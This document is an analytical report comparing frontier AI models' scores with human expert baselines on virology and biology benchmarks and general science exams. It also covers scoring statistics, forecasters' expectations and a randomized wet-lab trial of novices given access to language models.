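The VCT, MBCT and HPCT all use exact-match scoring. Someone who judges each of n statements correctly with probability p, with independent errors, can expect a score of pⁿ. With six statements,

0.8⁶ = 26% and 0.9⁶ = 53%

so someone who is right about nine statements in ten scores twice as high as someone who is right about eight in ten. The ratio between the two scores is (0.9 / 0.8)ⁿ, which is 1.6 for four statements and 3.2 for ten. The same modest edge could therefore produce a relative score of +60% or +220%, depending only on the length of the questions.

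The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is unlikely because the statements in one question concern the same experiment. A person who understands what went wrong will tend to judge them all correctly. An expert who fully understands 60% of the questions and guesses on the rest would judge 80% of the statements correctly, like the weaker answerer above, but would score about 61% instead of 26%.

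Exact-match scoring can therefore reverse a ranking. An expert could judge more statements correctly than a model and still score lower if the expert's errors were spread over more questions. One could easily check whether this happened on the VCT by comparing the share of statements that experts and models judged correctly.

However, strict scoring has a practical justification. In the houseplant example, a student who correctly suspects the leaf extract but also blames a working reagent will waste time replacing that reagent. Someone who reliably gets the whole diagnosis right is more useful than the difference in scores per statement suggests, though probably not twice as useful.

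### How uncertain are scores from a few dozen people?

Suppose the 36 virologists' individual scores had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for their mean would be

22.1 ± 2.03 × 15 / √36 = 22.1 ± 5.1

or about 17% to 27%. The 15 points are an assumption, but the true figure has an upper limit. Scores between 0% and 100% with a mean of 22.1% can't have a standard deviation above about 42 points, and would reach it only if every virologist scored either 0% or 100%. Even then, the interval would end at about 36%, well below o3's 43.8%. Chance in the choice of virologists is therefore a poor explanation for o3's lead.

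The models' earliest leads over the experts are less certain. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 26.9%, which is within even the narrower interval, so models may have passed the experts' true mean somewhat later than June 2024.

The percentiles are also uncertain because they are based on only 36 virologists. Gemini 1.5 Pro outscored 24 of them. If the 36 were a random sample, the 95% interval for the share of all such virologists it would outscore is about 49% to 81%. Because that interval includes 50%, the evidence that it beat the median virologist in February 2024 falls just short of the usual statistical standard. For o3, which outscored 34, the interval is 81% to 99%. The pre-release version of GPT-5.5 outscored all 36, but that result is still compatible with one in ten such virologists being better.

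Luck also affects these comparisons when experts answer few questions, and SecureBio notes that its experts often answered only a subset of a test. But this luck pulls a strong model's percentile towards 50%, because it lets some weaker experts outscore the model, so it can't explain a result as high as 94%.

OpenAI's threshold on TroubleshootingBench is much less certain, because it depends on roughly the third-best score in a group of 12. In random samples of 12 scientists, the third-best score would usually fall between the 52nd and 95th percentiles of the whole population. The 36.4% threshold might therefore be a typical scientist's score or an exceptional one.

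### Errors that favour one side

Few experts answered each VCT question. For every question to get even one answer, the 36 experts would have to answer nine questions each. Three answers per question would require 27 from each expert, or roughly seven to 13 hours of work at the permitted pace. Having few answers per question doesn't bias the mean, but it makes it hard to tell whether a question was difficult or an expert just did badly on it. It also rules out a reliable consensus score, which would probably be higher than the mean.

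The gap between the VCT's headline scores could be too large if the experts' subsets of questions were harder than average, or too small if they were easier. The expert percentile doesn't have this problem.

Tired or poorly paid participants may have made less effort, which would lower the expert score and so favour the models. Exact-match scoring makes this worse, because one careless answer makes the whole question wrong. An expert who knows everything but slips on 5% of the statements would score only 74% on six-statement questions. If experts could have matched o3's 43.8%, slips alone would explain their 22.1% only if they misjudged about 11% of the statements they could have judged correctly. That is a lot for specialists with up to half an hour per question, but not impossible for people who had lost interest. Data on pay and on the time experts spent would help to settle this.

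SecureBio removed questions that people could answer by searching the web, which probably lowered the experts' score more than the models'. It received a little over 500 questions and kept 322. In the worst case, it dropped the other 178 or so only because they were searchable, and both the experts and o3 would have answered all of them correctly. The experts would then have scored 50% on the full set and o3 64%, and o3's relative lead would have fallen from 98% to 28%. Leaving out searchable questions is reasonable, because nobody needs an expert or a model to answer them, but it means that o3's doubling of the experts' score applies only to problems a search engine can't solve.

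A wrong answer key penalises whoever gives the right answer. Even in the worst case, where the experts were right and o3 matched the wrong key each time, about 35 of the 322 keys would have to be wrong to eliminate o3's lead. If o3 was instead wrong under both the old and the corrected key, about 70 keys would have to be wrong. In the disputes that SecureBio noticed, several models consistently disagreed with the key. If the models were right in those cases, the test underestimates them.

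The low expert score also raises the question of how the question-writers and reviewers agreed on the answer keys if individual virologists find the consensus answer only 22% of the time. They probably agreed because it is easier to check a proposed answer than to find one. Reviewers could also edit a question until its answer was clear, whereas the test-takers had to answer it as written.

**Model graders.** The multiple-response tests don't need a grader, but the open-ended ones do. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that automated graders recognise answers from their own model family and mark them more generously. Reflection's jury for World Class Bio consisted of Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b, which were also among the models it graded. The top scorer, Kimi K3, is a successor to Kimi K2.6. A correct mark required two of the three votes, so one biased juror couldn't pass a wrong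 answer alone. The bias might affect close rankings, but it would hardly affect a lead of more than 30 points over the experts.

AISI plots the best score so far from more than 30 systems and compares it with a single baseline, the average expert score. Picking the highest of many scores slightly favours the models, because the top score is usually a little inflated by luck, but AISI keeps this effect small by repeating each question ten times. The larger problem is that comparing the best model with the average expert may be unfair, since the best biologist might also do far better than the average one. SecureBio's percentile deals with this by comparing a model with each expert separately.

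### What published guidance asks for

The STREAM standard, written by McCaslin and colleagues, two of whom work at SecureBio, lists what a report should include about a human baseline. For full credit, a report must give the details in the table, explain how the testers recruited participants, include a measure of uncertainty, and state how long participants actually spent on a typical question. It must also disclose whether the humans answered only some of the questions. All of this must appear in the report itself, even if another document already describes it.

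By this standard, OpenAI's 2025 model card is strongest on ProtocolQA, where it gives the number of scientists, their qualifications and two summary scores. It doesn't give a margin of error for the human scores, or the scientists' working conditions or incentives. It also doesn't identify the people behind its 40% virology baseline. AISI's report describes the experts' qualifications but not their number, and refers readers to a separate page on methods. SecureBio's account of the VCT explains the matching clearly but leaves out the group's size and pay. STREAM is meant for AI developers' reports on their models, so AISI and SecureBio weren't obliged to follow it. A gap in a report also doesn't prove that the test was badly run. Still, readers can't rule out weak effort by the experts without knowing what they earned or how long they worked.

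On sample size, McCaslin and colleagues cite work by K. Wei and colleagues (2025), who recommend a power calculation, which gives the number of participants needed to detect a difference of a certain size. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, an 80% chance of detecting a lead of d points requires about

n = (2.8 × 15 / d)²

experts. A five-point lead requires about 71, twice as many as took the VCT, while o3's lead of almost 22 points requires only about four. The VCT group was therefore large enough to show that o3 was ahead, but too small to date the first crossing precisely.

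*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) adds that people and models should have the same instructions, answer format and tools. The VCT's experts answered in the same format as the models. Reflection gave its models no tools or web access, but the original VCT experts could search the web, which favours the experts. In OpenAI's August 2025 tests the models could browse, and OpenAI doesn't state in the model card whether the scientists could. If they couldn't, the comparison favoured the models, and the models' low ProtocolQA scores are stronger evidence of weakness in troubleshooting protocols.

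The same framework proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education as the baseline. That suits a comparison with people in general, but it sets the bar far too low for these tests. A typical adult can't troubleshoot a virology experiment, so we would learn little about a model from knowing that it outscored one.

### Which leads survive if the experts really deserved twice the score?

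Doubling the expert score is a simple way to allow for all these errors at once. This correction is stricter on some tests than on others, so the table also shows a second one, which halves the experts' error rate instead. The table leaves out the Grok models' VCT scores, because it is unclear which version of the test they took, and the scores of models that refused more than a third of a test.

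| Test | Expert score | Doubled | With errors halved | Best model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Class Bio | 14% | 28% | 57% | 63.2%, refusals excluded |
| VCT, original | 22.1% | 44.2% | 61.1% | 52.0% |
| VCT, revised, text-only | 21.1% | 42.2% | 60.6% | 56.4% |
| HPCT | 31% | 62% | 65.5% | 64.7% |
| MBCT | 33% | 66% | 66.5% | 59.3% |
| AISI biology questions | 38% | 76% | 69% | about 61% |
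| AISI biology troubleshooting | 44% | 88% | 72% | about 84% |
| WMDP-Bio | 61% | impossible | 80.5% | 90.9% |

The two corrections give very different results. Halving the experts' errors eliminates the models' leads on the VCT, HPCT and MBCT, but not on AISI's troubleshooting questions or WMDP-Bio. The lead on World Class Bio remains only if refusals are excluded, because GPT-5.2 Pro's raw score is about 53%. Leads are more likely to remain after doubling the experts' scores on tests where those scores were lowest.

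Doubling the experts' score is a realistic correction for the VCT. With six independent statements per question, experts would only have to improve from 78% to 87% accuracy per statement, which a few virologists might manage by conferring. To double their score on AISI's troubleshooting questions, experts would have to eliminate almost four fifths of their errors. On ProtocolQA, the scientists' consensus score is only 29% above their median. The same relative increase would take AISI's experts from 44% to about 57%, still far below the best models. The models' lead on AISI's questions therefore disappears when the expert score is doubled mainly because the experts started so high.

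On MBCT, the best model also scored less than twice the 33% used as the expert score, although the GPT-5.5 pre-release version outscored every expert who took the test. Selecting the better experts from that group wouldn't have put them ahead of the model, but better conditions might have. The 33% is only an upper bound on the experts' median. If the true median was below about 29.6%, the best model scored more than twice the median.

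If the expert scores were doubled, models would still have passed them on World Class Bio, the VCT and HPCT, though on HPCT by less than three points on a 100-question test. Models would not have passed the doubled scores on MBCT, WMDP-Bio or either set of AISI biology questions. On the VCT, o3 fell one or two questions short of the doubled score of 44.2%, so the date models passed the experts would move from 2024 to November 2025 if Claude Opus 4.5's 48% comes from the original test, and otherwise to April 2026 at the latest.

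## When models passed experts in biology and in general science exams

Models passed the typical virologist on the VCT between February and June 2024, three to seven months before a model passed PhD scientists on GPQA Diamond, a widely used graduate-level science exam. The virologists averaged only 22.1% on their test, while the scientists scored just under 70% on theirs, and this difference explains most of the apparent lead in biology.

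### The general exams and their expert scores

The 89.8% expert score for MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects, is an estimate that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) made in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. For questions from exams with published results, they used the score of a test-taker at the 95th percentile, which is about 87% for the US medical licensing exam. For the rest, they made an educated guess. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, scored 43.9% on MMLU.

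OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives MMLU scores of 88.0% for GPT-4o and 92.3% for o1-preview, an early version of o1 released in September 2024. Models had passed the expert estimate by that month at the latest. Another company's model may have passed it first, since GPT-4o was less than two points short in May and OpenAI lists only its own models. MMLU scores can't rise much further, because the error rate that Gema and colleagues estimated limits them to about 93 or 94%.

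The full GPQA has 448 four-option questions. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts with or working towards a PhD scored 65% on them. Skilled non-experts scored 34% after searching the web for more than half an hour on average. GPQA Diamond keeps the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

Published expert scores for GPQA Diamond differ by more than ten points. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) gives 81.3%. OpenAI recruited its own PhD experts, who scored just under 70%, according to a news article excerpted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. If the 81.3% comes from the original checkers, a new group of experts gives a fairer baseline, because the checkers' own correct answers determined which questions were kept, which inflated their score.

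On GPQA Diamond, o1-preview passed the 70% expert baseline in September 2024 with a score of 73.3%, and o1 scored 77.3%. Both scores would fall short of a baseline of 81.3%. o1-preview's lead over the 70% baseline is narrow, since the standard error on 198 questions is about three points. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, from May 2026, still treats GPQA Diamond as useful for separating leading models.

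Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried every submitted question on leading models and rejected those the models could answer. The top score had reached about 38% by February 2026, according to *Watson & Holmes* (2026), and newer models have probably scored higher.

This exam doesn't seem to have a measured expert baseline. *ReThinker* (2026) gives experts an average above 90% but no details of who took the exam, which would heavily affect the figure. About 45% of the text-only questions are mathematics and 10% are biology or medicine. A biologist who correctly answered 90% of the biology and medicine questions and nothing else would score about 9%, far below the best models. If a specialist in the exact subject answered each question, the experts might well score over 90%, far above the best model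 of February 2026.

### The crossings in order

The table lists cases where a model passed experts in general science or biology, by model release date. The last column gives the month when the questions or the first results became public.

| Test and baseline | Field | Expert score | First known crossing | Public since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | biology | 60 or 61% | 2023 at the latest | March 2024 |
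| AISI biology questions, average | biology | 38% | start of 2024 | December 2025 |
| VCT, median virologist | biology | – | February 2024 (Gemini 1.5 Pro), borderline | April 2025 |
| VCT, mean | biology | 22.1% | June 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | April 2025 |
| AISI biology troubleshooting, average | biology | 44% | mid-2024 | December 2025 |
| GPQA Diamond, OpenAI's PhD experts | general | just under 70% | September 2024 (o1-preview) | late 2023 |
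| MMLU, estimate | general | 89.8% | September 2024 at the latest (o1-preview) | September 2020 |
| OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific, median | biology | 57% | December 2024 at the latest | December 2024 |
| VCT, best of five teams | biology | – | April 2025 (o3) | 2025 |
| AISI troubleshooting with images | biology | 42%, 48% and 64% | mid-2025 | December 2025 |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended, median | biology | 42% | between August 2025 and March 2026 | July 2024 (original questions) |
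| VCT, all 36 virologists | biology | – | by April 2026 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | April 2025 |
| OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific, consensus | biology | 80% | April 2026 (GPT-5.5 Pro, refusals excluded) | December 2024 |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended, consensus | biology | 54% | not by April 2026 | July 2024 (original questions) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | general | none measured | – | January 2025 |

The two general exams fall in the middle of the list. Models had passed experts on at least one biology test by 2023 and were still passing them on others in April 2026, so the dates for the biology tests are spread much further apart than the few months between the VCT and GPQA Diamond. Models passed biologists before other scientists on some biology tests but not on others.

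Two protocol tests in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) show how much a model's standing against experts depends on the experts' score, even within one narrow subject. By July 2025, some models had passed the expert score of 38.4% on a test of finding errors in protocols. On the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA, DeepSeek-R1 scored 76.9%, below the experts' 79%.

Refusals can also hide whether a model has passed experts. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), an OpenAI paper, describes a set of long-form questions on biological risk with an expert baseline of about 20%. OpenAI's released models scored roughly 0% because they always refused, so their scores don't show whether they know less than the experts.

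### Crossings that nobody saw at the time

After the tests became public, models took about ten months to pass the experts on GPQA Diamond and up to four years on MMLU. On the VCT, they were already ahead 10 to 14 months before the first results came out.

How the tests were built explains part of this. For Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues discarded the questions that models could answer, so no model could start out ahead of experts. SecureBio screened the VCT questions against non-experts with a search engine and did not remove those that models could already answer. Models can already be ahead of experts when a test like that is released.

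The time between a test's publication and the point when models pass experts mostly reflects how strong models already were when the test was written, so it is a poor measure of how quickly they learned the subject. When Hendrycks and colleagues published MMLU, the largest version of GPT-3 was the only one that clearly beat guessing. The VCT came out five years later, after the release of o1.

In the article that Human Progress excerpted, Andrew White, a chemist at FutureHouse, said that observers had been disappointed by how little chatbots had improved at scientific tasks since GPT-4, and that o1 changed this. In the 18 months between GPT-4 and o1, models had passed the typical virologist on the VCT and the average PhD holder on both of AISI's sets of written biology questions. None of those results was public yet, so scientists had little evidence of this progress.

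### How capable the models had to be

Release dates depend partly on companies' schedules, so it helps to know how capable a model had to be overall before it outscored each group of experts. The Epoch Capabilities Index, by Epoch AI, combines a model's scores on many tests into one number.

| Model | Release | Epoch index | GPQA Diamond | Virologists outscored on the VCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 50.6% | 53% |
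| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.9 | 73.3% | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | – | 94% |

GPT-4o matched the median virologist's score while scoring 19 points below the expert scientists on GPQA Diamond. A model could therefore match a typical virologist with an index at least seven points lower than that of the first model to outscore those scientists. The difference may be larger, because Gemini 1.5 Pro had passed the median virologist before GPT-4o existed.

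The seven points probably overstate how much harder GPQA Diamond was to pass. Many of the tests in the index cover mathematics and programming, where reasoning models made their biggest gains, and those gains raise the index without raising virology scores. On one competition mathematics exam, for example, OpenAI reports 9.3% for GPT-4o and 44.6% for o1-preview.

The order reverses if models are compared with top virologists instead of average ones. The usual VCT baseline is an average, whereas the MMLU estimate is meant to represent test-takers at around the 95th percentile. The first model known to have outscored about 95% of the virologists was o3, which has an index of 147.1, 11 points higher than o1-preview's. It came out at least seven months after models had passed the MMLU estimate.

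### The VCT and GPQA Diamond with equal baselines

To separate the effect of the expert score from that of the subject, one can ask when models would have passed each test if experts had scored the same on all of them.

The GPQA scores first need a correction for guessing. With four options, the share of the answers that a test-taker knows is about

(score − 25%) / 75%

so a score of 70% corresponds to knowing 60% of the answers. For GPT-4, which scored 39% when GPQA came out, the figure is 19%. It is 34% for GPT-4o and 64% for o1-preview. Random answers earn very little on the VCT, so its scores can stay as they are.

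If the GPQA experts had known only 22% of the answers, like the virologists, GPT-4 would have scored just below them and GPT-4o well above them. Models would have passed the experts by May 2024, at about the same time as on the VCT.

If the virologists had instead scored 60%, the pre-release version of GPT-5.5, with 52.0%, would still have been behind them in April 2026. (This leaves out the higher Grok scores, because their answer format is unclear.)

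| Expert baseline, corrected for guessing | GPQA Diamond | VCT |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | by May 2024 | by June 2024 |
| 60% | September 2024 | not by April 2026 |

With a low expert baseline, models passed experts on the VCT and GPQA Diamond at about the same time, but with a high baseline, they passed experts on GPQA Diamond at least 19 months earlier. The early date at which models passed experts on the VCT is therefore not evidence that they learned practical virology sooner than graduate-level science.

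Models are more likely to pass experts early when the experts' scores are low, because questions that are hard for a specialist aren't necessarily as hard for a model. A model that got 40% of the questions right on every test, however hard the experts found it, would beat experts who scored 22% and lose to experts who scored 70%. In practice, some but not all of the questions that are hard for experts are also hard for models.

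The choice of questions also widened the gap between the two expert baselines. GPQA Diamond contains only questions that its expert checkers got right. The VCT has no such filter, and adding one could raise its expert score substantially. For example, if virologists had an 80% chance of correctly answering each of a tenth of the questions and a 16% chance on each of the rest, they would average 22%. On the questions that two virologists had both answered correctly, a third virologist would average 63%. Models might also find those questions easier, so it's hard to predict how the filter would change the date when models passed experts.

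The original result still matters despite this, because someone with a failed experiment wants to know whether a model gives better advice than a virologist colleague. Equal baselines matter for judging whether biology differed from other sciences.

### How fast models went from behind to ahead

The next table shows how far models were behind or ahead of experts at the start and end of each period, using 70% as the expert baseline for GPQA. A negative share of the gap means the model scored below the experts, with the difference given as a percentage of the points the experts missed.

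| Test | Period | Model score | Relative score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI biology questions | 2022 to start of 2024 | about 23% to 38% | −40% to 0% | −25% to 0% |
| AISI biology questions | start of 2024 to 2025 | 38% to about 61% | 0% to +60% | 0% to +37% |
| GPQA Diamond | March 2023 to September 2024 | 39% to 73.3% | −44% to +5% | −103% to +11% |
| MMLU | 2020 to September 2024 | 43.9% to 92.3% | −51% to +3% | −450% to +25% |
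| VCT | June 2024 to April 2026 | 26.9% to 52.0% | +22% to +135% | +6% to +38% |

The AISI biology questions are the only test here with model scores both well below and well above the experts' scores. That rise took about three years. The VCT series begins after models had already passed the experts, so it doesn't show how long they took to catch up.

On the AISI questions, models took one to two years to go from scoring 40% below experts to matching them. On GPQA Diamond, they went from 44% below to slightly ahead in 18 months. Relative to expert scores, models therefore improved about as fast in biology as in general science. But they closed a much larger share of the gap to a perfect score on GPQA Diamond, because they gained 34 points there, compared with 15 on the AISI questions, and expert scores were already closer to the maximum.

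Once models pass the experts, the relative score makes progress in biology look faster than it was, because the expert baselines are lower there. A perfect score would be only 43% above the experts on GPQA Diamond and 11% above them on MMLU, so no model can match the VCT's +135% on either exam.

Points per year aren't a fair measure of speed either. In a common statistical model of test scores, the expected score is

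1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

where x is the model's ability minus the difficulty of the questions. The same gain in ability, one unit of x, lifts a score of 50% to 73%, a score of 12% to 27% and a score of 90% to 96%. That is a gain of 23, 15 or 6 points for the same improvement. The spread of difficulty matters as well. If all the questions are about equally hard, scores shoot up when models reach that level, whereas a mix of easy and very hard questions produces a slow and steady rise.

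Phan and colleagues selected questions for Humanity's Last Exam that models got wrong, which pushed the first scores close to zero. According to *ReThinker*, most models scored below 10% on it, and the top score was about 38% by February 2026. That is a rise of nearly 30 points in about a year, while the best VCT score rose by 8.2 points in the year to April 2026. Because of how the questions were selected, the larger rise does not show that models learned general scholarship three or four times as fast as virology.

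### Did biology move separately from other sciences?

GPQA Diamond tests three sciences in one format, so its scores by subject can be compared more directly. OpenAI published these scores for GPT-4o and both o1 models, and *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* gives the number of questions in each subject. The last column breaks down o1's 26.7-point gain over GPT-4o by subject.

| Subject | Questions | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | Contribution to o1's gain |
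|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 19 | 61.6% | 65.9% | 69.2% | 0.7 points |
| Chemistry | 93 | 40.2% | 59.9% | 64.7% | 11.5 points |
| Physics | 86 | 59.5% | 89.4% | 92.8% | 14.5 points |

Almost all of the rise that took models past the experts came from physics and chemistry. Biology, GPT-4o's best subject, improved least. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* found that other reasoning models also gained a lot in physics but lagged in chemistry and biology. The paper suggests this may be because physics problems often break down into several simpler mathematical steps, while the other two subjects depend more on specialised knowledge.

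The biology scores are very rough because there were only 19 biology questions. When OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts at each question, GPT-4o got 12 right, o1-preview 14 and o1 13. OpenAI also gives no separate expert score for biology, so its results can't show when models passed experts in that subject.

On the VCT, by contrast, models went from outscoring 53% of the virologists (GPT-4o) to outscoring 89% (o1) over the same period. Step-by-step reasoning may have helped more with practical virology than with the GPQA biology questions, which would make sense because troubleshooting involves ruling out causes one after another. But 19 questions and 36 virologists are too few to be sure.

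On AISI's tests, models led experts by more in biology than in chemistry, but the expert baseline was also lower in biology, at 38% compared with 48%. A model that scored 55% on both sets of questions would beat the biologists' score by 45% and the chemists' by only 15%. The different baselines could explain much of the larger lead in biology.

SecureBio's researchers see little sign that AI progress in biology differs from progress in other fields. Cai said in his December 2025 talk that trends in other fields seem to line up with those in biology, so someone with a good sense of where AI is heading in general can probably apply it to biology. He gave no correlation figures. A high correlation would be weak evidence anyway, because scores on almost any two tests rise together as newer models replace older ones. Comparing models released at about the same time would be more informative, because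 it would show whether the better general models are also better at biology.

SecureBio now has the data to compare models' biology ability with their general ability. Its dashboard, which covers nine companies and more than three years of models, includes a Bio Capabilities Index that uses the same method as the Epoch index but combines only biology test results. On a plot of each model's biology index against its general index, a model that was unusually good at biology would sit above the trend, and one whose developer had removed biological data from its training would probably sit below it. Values on the two indices aren't interchangeable, since each index depends on its own set of tests, but a model's distance from the trend would still be meaningful. SecureBio's announcement doesn't give any index values.

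### Forecasters expected the crossing after 2030

Before the VCT results came out, experts and experienced forecasters thought models were years away from matching top virologists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. The survey included a question about when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT.

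The median respondent expected a model to match a top team of virologists on a virology troubleshooting test only after 2030, according to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The Forecasting Research Institute then worked with SecureBio to measure how well such teams do, and found that o3, released in April 2025, already matched the top team. The typical forecast was therefore wrong by more than five years.

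One weakness of the original VCT baseline is that the virologists worked alone. Here the comparison was with the strongest of five teams. The institute's summary doesn't give the teams' scores, but if they answered a representative sample of the questions, the top team can't have scored much above o3's 43.8%, which is about twice the average for a single virologist. Conferring may well have helped the virologists a lot, but not enough to put them clearly ahead of o3.

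The forecasts were wrong partly because respondents underestimated what models could already do. The institute says models reached some of the capabilities within months of the survey. By late 2024, o1 had outscored 32 of the 36 individual virologists, but SecureBio hadn't published that yet. A respondent who assumed models were still well behind a typical virologist would have expected a long wait even with a realistic idea of how fast models improve. The survey is therefore better evidence that experts didn't know what current models could do than that they misjudged the pace of progress.

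Most experts in the survey expected the capabilities on the institute's list to arrive between 2030 and 2040. The institute thinks models have probably reached a second of these capabilities, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI matched the top team of virologists. That condition now holds. But most of the experts thought it was years away, and they may have imagined a world in which AI was also far more advanced in other ways, so the 1.5% isn't a measurement of the danger from o3. Their estimate fell back to 0.4% in a scenario with safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

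Forecasters sometimes expect too much of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares forecasts with the results of a trial in a real laboratory. The forecasters had expected novices with access to a model to do much better than they did.

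## Trials of laboratory work with people and robots

The trial that these forecasters misjudged took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. For eight weeks, the research nonprofit Active Site gave 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions. Half could use the internet and the leading language models of the time, and the other half had only the internet. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

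Researchers usually call the help people get from a model "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids this label because it presumes an improvement, and there was none on this trial's main measure.

### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Participants had five tasks: pipetting accurately, keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA (the cloning task), producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The cell, cloning and virus tasks formed the core sequence. Participants had to find their own methods and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could repeat tasks as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group a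 sample came from.

The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. Active Site chose them for their scores on the VCT, ProtocolQA and CloningScenarios, so the trial is a fairly direct test of whether such scores carry over to the bench. The success rates for single tasks come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

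| Task | With models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The main result depends on the nine people who succeeded, four with models and five without. Two more successes in the model group would have given it the higher success rate. The 95% interval for the ratio of the model group's success rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut novices' chances of success to about a quarter or more than doubled them.

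Active Site had planned for far higher success rates, 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the rates it saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The forecasters had expected 27% with models and 12% without, a ratio of 2.25, which is inside the interval. They were much further off about how hard the work is, since 27% of the model group would have been 21 people and only four succeeded.

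The main measure also depends heavily on a few able participants. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before starting on the virus, so anyone who managed both cloning and virus production had completed the core sequence. If success at those two tasks were unrelated, about 16% × 18% = 2.9% of the model group and 18% × 12% = 2.2% of the internet group would have managed both. The actual rates were two to three times as high, so the same people tended to succeed at both. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how much models helped the average novice, who failed with or without one.

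To use more of the data, Hong and colleagues later fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that access to language models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability that the language models helped at all. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, but this analysis wasn't part of the original plan, and no effect is still possible.

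The clearest sign that models helped was in cell culture, where the group using them succeeded about six days earlier and with fewer attempts. Among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without (P = 0.025). Across four tasks, at least one result this strong would occur by chance about one time in ten.

Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps and found the model group ahead on 21 (Active Site's summary counts 16 of 17). These counts are weaker evidence than they look because anyone who drops out at an early step is missing from all the later ones. A group that starts well therefore stays ahead even if the model doesn't help with the later steps.

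### Wrong choices in the cloning task

Cloning was the only one of the five tasks on which the model group did worse. Before starting any lab work, participants had to work out which pieces of DNA to combine and by which method. By the original count, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials requested the correct ones, but only 12 went on to succeed. The other 44 seemed to have known what to do but lacked the manual skill to do it.

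In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND used the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models to show that this was mistaken. Many of the 56 had requested several candidates, including the correct ones, but then used a wrong combination. Only 33 people used a correct combination in their last attempt, and four of those used an unsuitable method, leaving 29 who could have succeeded.

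The success rate at the bench therefore rises from 12 out of 56 (21%) to 12 out of 29 (41%). If all 60 had made a workable choice and succeeded at that rate, about 25 people, or 32% of the model group, would have completed the task, compared with the 18% of the internet group who did. This estimate is optimistic, since the people who chose correctly were probably more careful at the bench too.

Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Hong and colleagues saw the same pattern when the model group submitted its first requests sooner than the internet group but was right no more often.

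Wrong advice explains part of the weak result, but it's hard to say how much. Rodriguez and colleagues looked at the last attempt, so a person who began with the right combination, failed at the bench and then switched to a wrong one counts as having chosen wrongly. Some participants may also have ignored good advice. The internet group made mistakes too, so correcting only the model group's choices exaggerates the benefit of better models. Poor technique may also explain much of the result, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed.

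### Novices with models on written tasks

Models help novices considerably with written protocols. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol for a virology procedure. The odds of producing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for people with models as for people with only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this doesn't mean 4.7 times as many feasible protocols. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 54% of the model group would have.

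Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biology tasks, including several of the tests on which models outscore experts. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, alternating between using models and not using them. Another 47, with a technical education and some programming experience, did longer computing tasks. Overall, access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16 times more accurate", but 4.16 is a ratio of odds, and accuracy increased by a factor of about 3.5.

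The table shows the tests for which the paper's text gives scores. A dash means that it gives none.

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Models alone | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | – | 22.2% |
| HPCT | 10.4% | 41.3% | 41.1% on average | 31.0% |
| MBCT | – | 25.3% | 49.2% | 32.5% |
| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2% | 60.5% | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8% | 10.7% on average, 21.1% at best | – |

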